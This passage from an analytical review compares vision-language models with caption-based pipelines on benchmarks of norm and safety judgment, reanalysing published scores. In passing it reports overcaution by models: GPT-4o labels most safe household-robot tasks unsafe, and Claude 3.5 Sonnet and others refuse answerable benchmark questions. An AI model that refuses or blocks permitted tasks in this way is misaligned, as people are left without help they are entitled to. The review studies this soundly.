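However, "reasoning" here also includes following instructions and using an unusual answer like "impossible" when it applies, and the caption pipelines and direct models got different instructions. Each model got four worked examples. The pipelines' examples had the same form as the test items, an action followed by a description. The direct models' examples had words such as "a photo of river park" in place of the picture, so these models never saw an example with a real image. Han and colleagues also told the pipelines, but not the direct models, to imagine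 being in the scene and about to perform the action. These differences could explain some of the direct models' tendency to answer "okay".

Han and colleagues also scored the models' explanations and took GPT-4's higher scores as further evidence that the direct models reason poorly. This evidence is weaker, because the explanation scores mostly repeat the verdict scores. They measure how many words an explanation shares with the annotators' explanations, and they are zero whenever the verdict is wrong. A model that always answers "okay" therefore gets zero for every situation with one of the other two labels, however good its explanations are. On situations labelled "wrong", GPT-4 averaged 14.2 on one of the measures and InstructBLIP with Vicuna averaged 3.8. Counting only correct verdicts, the averages are about 23 and 25. The second figure comes from only about 29 situations, but it gives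 no sign that InstructBLIP explained its correct verdicts any worse than GPT-4 did.

### The same language model on both sides

The winning pipelines used ChatGPT and GPT-4, and no direct model in the test was built on a comparable language model. Vicuna-13B, an open language model used in every condition, gives the fairest comparison available. It scored 39.9 when given only the action and 42.1 when working from captions. Of the two direct models built on it, InstructBLIP scored 39.0 and LLaVA scored 34.3.

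Vicuna's pipeline still scores higher than InstructBLIP, but only by 3.1 points, while GPT-4's pipeline beats the best direct model by 32.8. Vicuna's small gain from captions came almost entirely from the impossible situations. It correctly judged about 24 more of those, along with 5 more okay situations and 2 fewer wrong situations. Neither a caption nor a picture helped Vicuna identify ordinary actions that were wrong in their setting.

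The scores are just as close together on the 1,049 situations that divided the annotators. Vicuna scored 70.0 with captions, InstructBLIP 69.3 and LLaVA 67.1. Always giving the same answer would score 66.7. Han and colleagues list Vicuna's score from the action alone as 71.6 in their main results and 69.5 in their detailed breakdown, so it isn't clear whether the captions helped.

This comparison suggests that most of the pipeline's lead came from a stronger reasoner rather than from replacing the picture with text. It isn't conclusive, because the direct models differ from plain Vicuna in more than their input. LLaVA's developers retrained Vicuna on instructions about images, while InstructBLIP's developers left it unchanged and trained the component that connects it to the image encoder. LLaVA's low score could therefore reflect damage to Vicuna's judgment during retraining as easily as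 a misreading of the picture. Further training on machine-written examples later raised LLaVA's average by 15.4 points, which also suggests that its training was a large part of the problem.

Models built on similar language models can perform very differently depending on their training. In *VIVA*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) showed models 1,240 pictures of situations such as a person struggling in water and had them choose the best of five responses. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, both built on versions of Vicuna-13B, got 33.5 and 80.0 percent right, where guessing would give 20. Because models that see the picture can differ this much, a gap of a few points between one of them and a pipeline that uses captions is weak evidence about pictures and captions in general.

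### Stronger vision-language models

By 2025, many vision-language models contained language models about as capable as those in the caption pipelines. *VIVA+* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, and language models working from captions written by GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions about 1,317 pictured situations. Some questions are about what a person in a given social role should do, and others are about who someone probably is or how an onlooker might misread the scene.

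Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, working from captions, performed comparably to the top models that saw the pictures. Its published average is 80.4 percent, just above GPT-4o's 80.3. But the averages for models that saw the pictures include two types of question about visual details, which the caption-based models didn't have to answer and on which GPT-4o did relatively badly. On the five types that both kinds of model answered, GPT-4o averages 83.4 percent and GPT-4.1, the best model that saw the pictures, averages 86.6.

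The following pairs compare related models on those five types.

| Judging from GPT-4o's captions | Average | Judging from the picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.4 | GPT-4o | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61.9 |

The two Qwen models are probably the closest match. The one that reads captions leads by 1.2 points, doing better on four types of question and worse on the fifth, which concerns unexpected behavior. GPT-4o wrote the captions, and it answers these five types of question better than Qwen2.5-VL-32B when both see the pictures. But GPT-4o isn't clearly better at perceiving what is in a picture, since it scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-32B on small visual details (63.5 percent against 72.8) and higher on picking out critical information (81.2 against 77.6). Captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-32B could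 therefore have made the lead larger or smaller.

Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on the 8B version of Llama 3.1, so this pair is also reasonably close, but here the direct model scored 4.6 points higher than the caption reader. Nearly all of the gap comes from questions about social roles, where the direct model scored 50.7 percent and the caption reader 29.9. On the other four types, the two are within about half a point of each other on average. The captions may leave out details of the scene that matter for the role, but the two models' later training could also have produced a gap limited to one type of question.

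The written questions supply much of the context, and those about physical constraints average 166 words. Hu and colleagues report no scores for models given only the questions, without a picture or caption, so it is unclear how much either one contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost points because it sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that the question mentioned something that wasn't in the picture. Those refusals were unrelated to seeing or judging.

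### The same model with text and with pictures

*Praxis-VLM* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison more directly by giving one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, both kinds of input. It uses VIVA and PCA-Bench, a test of decisions by robots and other agents, and replaces each picture with either a GPT-4o caption or a description from the dataset. The model did about as well with text as with pictures, and sometimes slightly better.

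Hu and colleagues infer that models can learn much of the reasoning behind such decisions from text, and they went on to train a model that way. The result fits that view, but it doesn't rule out that pictures contribute something captions can't. The captions again came from GPT-4o, which may have picked out the details that mattered for the decision. Some of the dataset's descriptions may also have interpreted the scene for the model. VIVA's developers began with one-sentence situations, such as people having difficulty lifting a baby stroller up a flight of stairs, and then searched for matching photographs. A model given such a sentence doesn't have to work out from the picture that anyone needs help.

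Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *MM-MoralBench*, which they later revised to include GPT-5. They had GPT-4o produce ten versions of each of 116 short written accounts of moral violations, then turned these into computer-generated pictures in which the main character speaks through a speech bubble. The models had to judge whether the behavior was wrong, name the moral principle it violated and choose what the character should say. Yan and colleagues then repeated the test with text descriptions instead of pictures. The scores, converted here to percentages, average the three tasks.

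| Model | Picture | Text | Picture minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2-8B | 47.6 | 68.1 | −20.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 43.3 | 62.0 | −18.7 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5-8B | 43.7 | 56.9 | −13.2 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 47.5 | 54.0 | −6.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 65.0 | 66.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-40B | 52.0 | 52.2 | −0.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 62.8 | 61.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.9 | 67.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 67.8 | +3.2 |
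| GPT-5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | +4.3 |

The weakest models score much lower with pictures than with text, while the three strongest score higher with pictures. Yan and colleagues warn that tests using only text may overestimate how well a model's morals match people's. Their figures support this for the weaker models, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score lower on the text test.

Yan and colleagues think the pictures give strong models useful context. Another possibility is that the descriptions omit something, such as the tone of the character's words. The overall scores are consistent with either explanation.

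These pictures are also quite different from photographs of a man reading at the wheel. Yan and colleagues created an acceptable version of a scene for the judgment task by keeping the picture and changing the words in the speech bubble. The verdict therefore depends on those words, and a weak model might fail because it reads text in images badly. In NormLens, the action stays the same and the verdict depends on the setting.

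### Text still helps in some newer tests

Text still has an advantage in some tests. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether models can apply what they know about values in 13 countries. It takes pairs of answers from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and turns each answer into a picture. Six models averaged 72.8 percent when they chose between the written answers and 62.6 percent when they chose between the pictures. They did worse with pictures even when they had correctly identified which answer each picture stood for, so misreading the pictures can't explain the whole drop.

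*ValueGround* addresses a somewhat different question from NormLens, because its pictures replace the answer options rather than the situation. Survey answers are originally sentences, and an illustration of an abstract opinion will usually be less clear than the sentence it illustrates. A photograph of a driver with a book isn't based on a sentence, and whoever captions it has to choose what to mention. But *ValueGround* does show that models can know a norm or value, recognize the picture and still have trouble combining the two.

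Captions can also make a language model's moral judgment look better than it is. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instructs the captioner to describe the moral dilemma in the image, including its consequences and "related moral conflict". A captioner that follows these instructions has already picked out what matters morally, so any good verdict is partly due to the captioner.

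On still pictures, the pipeline's large lead disappeared once vision-language models could reason comparably well. The closest pairs in *VIVA+* differ by a few points in either direction, Qwen2.5-VL did about equally well with text and pictures, and GPT-5 did better with pictures. But none of these tests repeats the original NormLens experiment, and there appears to be no published rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unknown how well a current model would judge the same 934 situations from the photograph, from its own caption and from the action alone.

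## What happens when the model is given a correct description of the scene?

In 2023, Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT correct descriptions of the photographs in NormLens, and its average score fell. The score should have risen if poor captions had been holding it down. In later experiments with other pictures, correct descriptions helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. These gains are hard to interpret because a description can do more than supply facts that a model missed.

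### Correct descriptions on NormLens

While helping to build NormLens, ChatGPT had classed every action in the dataset as wrong, yet in the test it correctly judged only 71.1 percent of the "wrong" situations. Han and colleagues suspected that errors in BLIP-2's captions had caused the mistakes. They replaced the captions with ground-truth descriptions, presumably from the original image collections, and ran ChatGPT again.

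| Label | BLIP-2 caption | Ground-truth description | Change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (187 situations) | 71.1 | 80.2 | about +17 |
| Okay (350) | 67.7 | 59.7 | about −28 |
| Impossible (397) | 52.9 | 42.1 | about −43 |
| Class average | 63.9 | 60.7 | about −54 in total |

The scores depend heavily on the description, and Han and colleagues conclude from this that visual reasoning is crucial for caption pipelines. But if ChatGPT had mainly lacked an accurate description of the scene, it should have done better overall when given one. Instead, it gave about 54 fewer correct verdicts out of 934.

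One possible reason is that nobody wrote the descriptions with the action in mind. Some came from COCO, whose captions describe a photograph in general terms. Others came from a collection of detailed narrations or from one that records what people infer from a picture. An accurate description can still leave out the object that the action requires. This could explain the drop on "impossible", but not the rise on "wrong".

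A general shift towards condemning would explain all three changes. A model that answers "wrong" more readily will judge more of the wrong situations correctly and more of the others incorrectly. The average of the "wrong" and "okay" scores rose only from 69.4 to 70.0, so there is little sign that ChatGPT got better at telling the two apart. Han and colleagues don't report which answers replaced which, so the shift is an inference from the totals.

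The shift may have gone in this direction because ChatGPT helped build the dataset. The image search matched photographs to ChatGPT's contrasting scenes by their descriptions, so the ground-truth description is likely to resemble a text that ChatGPT had already paired with the verdict "wrong". BLIP-2, by contrast, wrote a new description of the same photograph. When given the ground-truth description instead, ChatGPT could repeat its old verdict, including on the 747 situations where the annotators disagreed with it.

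BLIP-2 may still have missed something important in some of the photographs. GPT-4 had no part in inventing the situations, so the same comparison with GPT-4 would have been more informative, but Han and colleagues report it only for ChatGPT.

### Descriptions written for the judgment

MSSBench, a test from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), avoids descriptions that leave out the important fact. It has 1,960 picture-request pairs, half safe and half unsafe. For example, swinging a baseball bat is safe on a playing field but unsafe inside a store. In 1,200 of the pairs, the model acts as a chat assistant and the pictures are mostly ordinary photographs. In the other 760, it acts as a household robot and the pictures come from a simulator or an image generator.

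The developers wrote captions by hand and included the information needed to judge safety in each one. For the task of turning on a microwave, the caption could be "A knife is in the microwave." They asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 whether an activity was safe, giving each model the picture alone, the picture with the model's own caption, and the picture with the handwritten caption. The averages below, in percent, give equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, so guessing would score 50.

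| Models and task | Picture | Picture and own caption | Picture and handwritten caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, chat | 71.6 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Three proprietary models, chat | 89.5 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Five open models, robot | 52.4 | 48.4 | 58.6 |
| Three proprietary models, robot | 58.4 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

The proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gained almost nothing from correct captions in the chat task, and GPT-4o lost 1.6 points. The developers therefore say that visual understanding is not a significant bottleneck for these models in chat. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) later described the same experiment as showing that visual understanding is a key bottleneck. That description fits the open models and the robot task better than the proprietary models in chat.

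Even for the open models, better perception doesn't explain all of the gain in chat. Correct captions added 7.8 points on average, but the models' own captions, which contain no outside information about the scene, had already added 4.5. The developers found that open models sometimes mentioned the dangerous detail in a caption but ignored it when they judged the picture without one.

In the robot task, the models' own captions didn't help on average, apparently because they contained too much irrelevant detail. The handwritten captions did help. Besides being accurate, they show the model which fact matters by leaving out the rest. "A knife is in the microwave," for example, mentions nothing else in the kitchen.

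A further experiment on the robot task separates these two kinds of help. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first named what safety depended on, such as the contents of the microwave, and then took it into account when responding to the request. Next, the developers told the models the correct thing to check, and finally they told them what a correct check would find.

| What the developers supplied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
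|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.1 | 69.0 |
| What to check | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| What the check would find | 83.6 | 87.1 |

Knowing what to check raised Claude's score by 14 points and GPT-4o's by 13, while being told what was there added only another 7 and 5. Knowing to look inside a microwave before turning it on is safety knowledge, which better perception would not provide. In the driving case, the equivalent is knowing that whether one may read depends on whether the car is moving. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would count the whole difference as perception loss, although about two thirds of it comes from knowing what is relevant.

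### Facts and caution

The averages also don't show which models used the handwritten captions well and which simply became more cautious. With these captions, Claude's accuracy in the robot task rose from 45.2 to 65.7 percent on safe cases and from 69.4 to 90.3 percent on unsafe ones. A general increase in caution can't raise both figures, so the captions must have helped Claude tell the cases apart. LLaVA 1.6's accuracy rose from 7.9 to 76.4 percent on unsafe cases but fell from 93.4 to 52.8 percent on safe ones. Its average still rose by 14 points, but much of the change came from calling more cases of both kinds unsafe.

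GPT-4o was overcautious even with correct captions. It got 96.8 percent of the unsafe robot tasks right but only 27.0 percent of the safe ones, an average of 61.9 percent. In one example the developers mention, it judged that turning on a sink with a knife in it could injure someone. The instruction to look for a hint that the task was unsafe may have encouraged this. In the two-step experiment, GPT-4o scored 87.1 percent when it responded to the robot's task after being given the decisive fact. If people scored close to 100, its normative loss would be about 38 points with captions and 13 in the two-step experiment. The prompts and the supplied text both differ between the experiments, so neither figure isolates GPT-4o's knowledge of safety norms.

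*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines how much a change in caution alone can affect a score. It compares the probabilities that small open models assign to the answers "safe" and "unsafe" on the chat half of MSSBench. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe picture a higher risk score than its safe counterpart in 88.0 percent of 600 pairs, but labeled both pictures correctly in only 40.0 percent. It often ranked the two scenes correctly but put both on the same side of its cutoff. Moving the cutoff, with the pictures and the model unchanged, would have raised its accuracy from 69.8 to as much as 79.0 percent.

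That is about as large as the gain the open models got from correct captions in chat. Barrios and Barrios also found that a better cutoff could recover 1.5 points for Qwen3.5-2B under one wording of the instruction and 10.3 points under another. A description is also extra text, so it could easily move a model's cutoff in the same way.

Barrios and Barrios also tested current proprietary models from the pictures. On the 1,200 chat cases, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 88.4 percent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 74.2 percent and GPT-6 Luna 65.8 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the instructions differ. The newer models still make errors, but the cause is unknown because they were not retested with correct captions.

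The chat pictures are also flawed, because the safe ones are COCO photographs while the unsafe ones come from a web search and are usually larger. A rule that labels a picture unsafe if either side is longer than 640 pixels is right 82.3 percent of the time. Two of the best small models ranked the pictures almost as well after Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size, so they evidently didn't rely on size. Nobody appears to have run this check on the 2024 models in the table above.

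### Stories turned into comic strips

While MSSBench adds text to pictures, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu turned text into pictures in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*. GPT-4o wrote 30 stories of about 100 words, covering five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in line, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm has six versions. In two, someone follows the norm and is either praised or not. In three, someone breaks it and is met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander punishes both the offender and the people who let the offense pass.

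GPT-4o then divided each story into four scenes and drew them as a comic strip. The researchers edited some strips to make them coherent. Five models answered the same eight questions about every story and every strip. The questions covered what the norm was, whom it applied to, whether the character followed or broke it, and how others responded.

| Model | Stories | Strips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
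| GPT-4o | 98.75 | 92.5 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 97.5 | 85.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 | 76.7 | 15.3 |
| Average of all five | 95.33 | 83.58 | 11.75 |

If the stories were ground-truth descriptions of the strips, the models would lose nearly 12 points to perception and fewer than 5 to reasoning. But a strip may not show everything in its story. In one of the littering stories, a man on a park bench watches a woman throw away her cup and responds with "a meaningful gesture of praise". One of the eight questions is whether anyone praises the character for following the norm. The answer is explicit in the story, but someone looking at the strip has to decide whether a drawn smile or hand movement counts as praise. The strips that include praise were among the hardest for the models.

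Chowdhury and colleagues note that a few of the strips that show a scolding could equally illustrate a norm about being polite to others. A model that took such a strip to be about politeness would lose points without having misread anything in it. They also suspect that the strips about giving up a seat didn't depict the act clearly.

People also did slightly worse with the strips. One outside rater gave the same answers as the researchers to all 48 questions about the knocking stories, but to only 46 of the 48 about the knocking strips. Another rater, who judged the norm of keeping one's place in line, agreed with them on 47 questions about the stories and 46 about the strips. Together the raters gave one unexpected answer about the stories and four about the strips, a gap of about 3 points. If that gap held for all the strips, perhaps a quarter of the models' 11.75-point gap would come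 from the drawings. This estimate is rough because it rests on two people and two norms. Both raters also worked with both formats, so if they read the stories first, they may have found the strips easier to follow.

The strips also required the models to follow a sequence of events, unlike a single photograph of a man reading at the wheel. Each model first had to write out the story it saw in the strip and then answer from that story, so an early mistake could affect several answers. Two of the harder questions about the strips ask what happened at the beginning of the story, and a model that loses track of the panel order will get them wrong even if it recognizes everything in each panel.

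GPT-4o drew the strips and also scored highest on them, so it may have had an advantage with its own drawings. Chowdhury and colleagues had another image generator, Seedream 4.0, draw the six littering strips, and GPT-4o still scored highest. They take this to rule out bias. The result is some evidence against bias in the images, but it covers only one of the five norms and doesn't show whether GPT-4o had an advantage with stories it had written.

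The models did worst on the version with the punished bystanders, in both formats. Across stories and strips, median accuracy was 75 percent for this version, compared with 95.8 percent for ordinary violations and 90.6 percent for stories in which the character follows the norm. In particular, many models failed the question of whether a punisher punishes those who do not punish norm violators. They failed it even when they had the text, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. However, the question is worded confusingly, and it asks about events in the story, namely who punished whom. These results therefore don't show that the models misjudge whether such punishment is acceptable.

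None of the eight questions requires the model to decide whether the setting makes an exception to a norm. The model has to recognize whether the characters knock. The models' 95 percent average on the stories shows that they can follow a short account of someone keeping or breaking a familiar rule, but it is weak evidence of how they handle norms that have exceptions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

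### A picture that contains the description

In the experiments so far, a model might do worse with a picture because it failed to extract the facts. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* largely removes this possibility by printing the dilemma inside the image, next to a scene in the style of a sandbox video game. Each model also faced the same dilemma as plain text and in a caption condition, where it described the image and transcribed the printed text before deciding. All the models could transcribe the text with more than 95 percent similarity to the original.

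One set of dilemmas asks whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with ratios ranging from one person saved for every ten sacrificed to ten saved for every one sacrificed. These questions have no agreed answer, so the researchers tested whether the models' choices changed with the ratio. With plain text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 at the least favorable ratio and 0.6 at the most favorable. With the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. In most models, the caption condition gave results close to those for plain text.

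Llama lost its sensitivity to the numbers when given the image, even though it could read them and used them once it had written them down. Comparing only the text and image conditions could therefore misleadingly suggest a perception loss. The argument is still incomplete, because a model that can transcribe text on request may not fully process it when asked for a decision. The researchers compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but they don't test that idea. The effect also varies between models. Qwen3-VL-32B gave more consistent answers across formats than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

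### Failures without any picture

Some tests leave out pictures. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) introduce SNIC, which tests whether language models can use norms about physical objects to work out which object someone wants. For example, someone in a kitchen asks for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two contain leftover coffee. They presumably want the clean one if they are about to serve drinks, or a dirty one if they are washing up. The text lists the objects and states which are clean, dirty, broken or in use, so the model doesn't have to recognize any of this visually.

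Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 such scenes and showed them to 210 people. They kept the 51 in which the object favored by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. From these they generated 9,000 scenes by varying the objects and settings, 1,000 for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. In one conflict, a robot that is tidying up should deal with hazards before dirty items.

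They tested twelve language models with the description alone, with the description and a formal version that listed every object and property in logical notation, and with both of these plus a list of the norms. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Description | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
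| Phi-3 14B | 53.6 | 51.5 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 45.0 | 43.6 | 70.5 |

The formal version stated the facts as explicitly as possible and did not change the average score. Giving the models a list of the norms raised the average by about 27 points and brought GPT-4.1 close to a perfect score. Abrams and colleagues infer that the models lack strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given. In the driving case, this would be a failure at the third step, where the model identifies that the man is driving but does not retrieve the norm about watching the road.

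GPT-4.1 may also have known the norms already. The request for a mug is deliberately ambiguous, and the list showed the models which considerations the researchers wanted them to apply and which norm should take priority when norms conflicted. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning how the test would be scored.

The human answers make this more than a minor worry. Participants could select several objects, and the published rates for the 51 scenes imply that they chose the expected object alone in only half of the 460 answers. In another 34 percent, they chose it along with something else. Chance-corrected agreement between participants was at most 0.215 in any category, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was below zero in five of the nine categories.

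Eleven of the models also judged these 51 scenes from the description alone and averaged about 53 percent. People picked the expected object alone half the time, so the models' score is hard to call a failure, although the comparison is rough because participants could give more than one answer. The same models averaged 44 percent on the 9,000 generated scenes. Abrams and colleagues attribute the drop to greater variety and harder distractors. Another likely factor is that the four categories on which people agreed least make up 29 percent of the original scenes and 44 percent of the generated ones. Nobody independently checked the expected answers for the generated scenes.

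SNIC shows that a language model can depart from the expected answer even when the text gives it every relevant fact, which no image encoder could prevent. SNIC has no pictures to compare with the text, so it can't show how many of a vision-language model's errors on photographs have the same cause.

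## What does seeing the setting directly add?

In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei and colleagues tested six models on frames from first-person videos and on machine-written descriptions of the same videos, and five did better with the frames. But a text-only model with strong reasoning did about as well from the descriptions as several models did from the frames, so the results don't prove the paper's conclusion that language cannot fully capture features such as spatial relationships, visible emotions and physical movement. On NormLens, the best scores came from language models that read captions.

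### Choosing what to do next

*EgoNormia* has 1,853 questions about clips from Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of first-person footage of everyday activities. Each clip stops just before the person wearing the camera interacts with someone. A model chooses what the camera wearer should do next from five options, including "none of the above", and then chooses the best of five justifications. The main score counts a question as correct only if both choices are right. In a separate task, the model marks every sensible action.

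To draft the questions, a vision-language model described each clip, and a language model altered the description to create three other situations, for example by changing the camera wearer's role or intention. The language model then wrote a fitting action for each of the four situations. In an example from the instructions, the original situation is a pet owner walking a dog next to a road, and the correct action is to lead the dog along the sidewalk on a leash. One of the wrong options is to let the dog lead by its harness, which would be right for a blind person with a guide dog. The wrong options are therefore sensible actions in other situations, so choosing the right one depends on the context.

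Rezaei and colleagues removed questions whose answer was obvious without the video. Two people then watched each clip and had to agree on the best action, and they could write their own if none of the options fit. Fewer than half of the original 4,446 samples remained. For a verified subset of 200 questions, three more people also had to agree. On the full set, people scored 92.4 percent.

### The same questions with text and with video

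The models answered the questions with no other input (A), with a description written by Gemini 1.5 Flash (C), and with video (V). The video was given without sound, as a single image containing a grid of frames taken one second apart. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a model got both the action and the justification right. The last column, (C − A) / (V − A), is the share of the gain from video that the description also provides.

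| Model | No input (A) | Description (C) | Video (V) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 | 8% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 15.1 | No gain from video |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | Not tested | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1 | 36.5 | Not tested | |

GPT-4o and the two Gemini models gained much less from the description than from the video. But the description raised o3-mini's score by 26.5 points, more than the video added for GPT-4o (22.1) or Gemini 1.5 Pro (24.1). Both o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. How much a description helps therefore depends heavily on the model.

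InternVL 2.5, an open model, doubled its score with the description but gained nothing from the video, possibly because it couldn't make sense of a grid of small frames. For a model like that, a description supplies facts it can't extract for itself.

These figures come from the version published in July 2025, and some differ from those in the June preprint by Rezaei and colleagues. The scores of GPT-4o, o3-mini and the two Gemini 1.5 models are the same in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23.9 percent from descriptions in both versions, but its video score is 36.0 in the preprint and 25.5 in the published version. Its gain from seeing the video is therefore about 12 points in the preprint and less than 2 in the published version. The best score without any input rose from 22.1 in the preprint to 27.8 in the published version, slightly above the constant-choice baseline of 25.3. The best video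 score is about 54 in both versions, but it belongs to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the preprint and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the published version.

Results on the verified subset are similar. GPT-4o scored 21.0 percent from descriptions and 45.5 from video, Gemini 1.5 Pro 32.5 and 49.0, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 10.0 and 48.0. From descriptions alone, o3-mini scored 47.5, only three questions behind Gemini 1.5 Pro with video. Some other scores on this subset need caution because they are not multiples of 0.5, as percentages of 200 questions must be. They include the highest score, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.7, and several of the scores without any input. Some models were probably scored on only part of the subset.

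### Gemini 1.5 Flash and its own descriptions

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.7 percent from video but only 14.7 percent from descriptions it had written itself, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Given the same descriptions, o3-mini scored 41.5 percent. At least 26.8 percent of the questions must therefore be ones that o3-mini got right from the text and Flash got wrong. Apart from lucky guesses, the text held enough information to answer these questions, and Flash failed to use it.

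It is less clear why Flash did so much better with the frames. One possible reason is that a model that sees the whole scene can rule out options involving objects that aren't there. The instructions tell models not to do this, but a model may do it anyway. This is riskier with a description, which may leave out objects that are in the scene. Some of the benefit of seeing the setting could then come from matching options to objects and not from better judgment of what the setting calls for.

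Flash's score from text is also well below the constant-choice baseline. Even on the action alone, it was right only 17.7 percent of the time, while random guessing among the five options would be right 20 percent of the time. A vague description should leave a model guessing among the plausible options, which wouldn't push its score below chance, so something seems to have drawn Flash towards wrong answers.

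Refusals can't be the reason. Rezaei and colleagues count a refusal as an error, but Flash refused only 2 of the 1,853 questions when it had descriptions. It refused 110 with no input, and excluding those would raise that score only from 12.2 to about 13 percent. Refusals lowered some of the video scores more, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 157 questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 300.

A more likely cause is that models answered "none". The instructions reserve this option for when the model is certain that no action is appropriate, but a model with little information may choose it anyway. Rezaei and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The filtering may also have contributed, because it keeps more of the questions on which a model's first guess is wrong. Models with similar first guesses will then score below chance without input, and they will still do so when given a description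 that doesn't change their answers.

### Is language the limit?

Rezaei and colleagues base their claim about language on the observation that even o3-mini, working from rich descriptions, did worse than models that saw the video. This holds for only seven of the 15 models for which they report video scores. Seven others scored below o3-mini's 41.5 percent, and one tied with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, 12.4 points ahead of o3-mini, but it may also reason better. The closest relative of o3-mini in the test, o4-mini, scored 50.0 percent with video, but it is a newer model, so the 8.5-point difference can't be attributed to the video alone.

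The task of marking every sensible action gives a different result. The score is the number of actions that both the model and the annotators marked, as a percentage of the number that either marked.

| Model | No input | Description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 66.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.0 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.6 | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 |
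| o3-mini | 51.9 | 65.0 | Not tested |

Here, five of the six models with both scores did better with the description than with the video, and Flash did about equally well with either. GPT-4o gained 10.1 points from the description and only 3.7 from the video. Choosing the single best action may require finer details than recognizing sensible ones, so these results don't show that the descriptions were complete. But GPT-4o and Flash clearly got useful information from the descriptions, and it helped surprisingly little with the main task.

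The way the questions were written is another reason to doubt the claim. The first draft of each correct answer came from a written description, and each wrong option fits an altered version of that description. The difference between the correct answer and the wrong options is therefore often easy to put into words, such as whether the camera wearer is blind. But the people who checked the questions worked from the video and could replace the answers, so some of the final questions may still depend on something only the video shows.

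How much video helps depends on the format in which the model receives it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's main score was 45.3 percent with the grid of frames but 32.3 percent with the video file, only 1.6 points higher than with the description. Video improved its choice of action in both formats, from 37.3 percent with the description to 48.9 percent with the file and 51.9 percent with the grid.

Above all, a claim about language in general requires more than one set of descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote all the descriptions used here, and Rezaei and colleagues don't report having anyone check them against the videos. Flash got more than half of the questions wrong when given the videos, so it may well have misread many of the scenes it described. Any mistake in a description would mislead every model that read it.

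A better test would have people answer from the descriptions alone. If they scored close to 92.4 percent, the descriptions would contain enough information, and the models' errors would come from how they use it. If people did much worse, the next step would be to repeat the test with careful descriptions written by people. There would be good evidence that words can't convey what matters only if people did much worse with those too.

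### What a description leaves out

Machine descriptions leave out details, even if language could in principle express most of them. Rezaei and colleagues publish an instruction for describing clips, listed with their instructions for writing questions. If they also used it for the test, each description had room for about 200 words on the scene, followed by a note on the action in every third frame. The instruction covers the camera wearer's role, the relationships between people, their emotions, the surroundings, the formality of the setting and the stage of the activity. It doesn't mention how far apart people are or what is within reach.

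The correct action can depend on distance. In the clip of the hiker stuck in the mud, the correct action is to go to dry ground and let the hiker hold on for support. This depends on whether there is dry ground close enough for the hiker to reach someone standing on it. The description "A hiker has a boot stuck in the mud" is accurate but omits that information.

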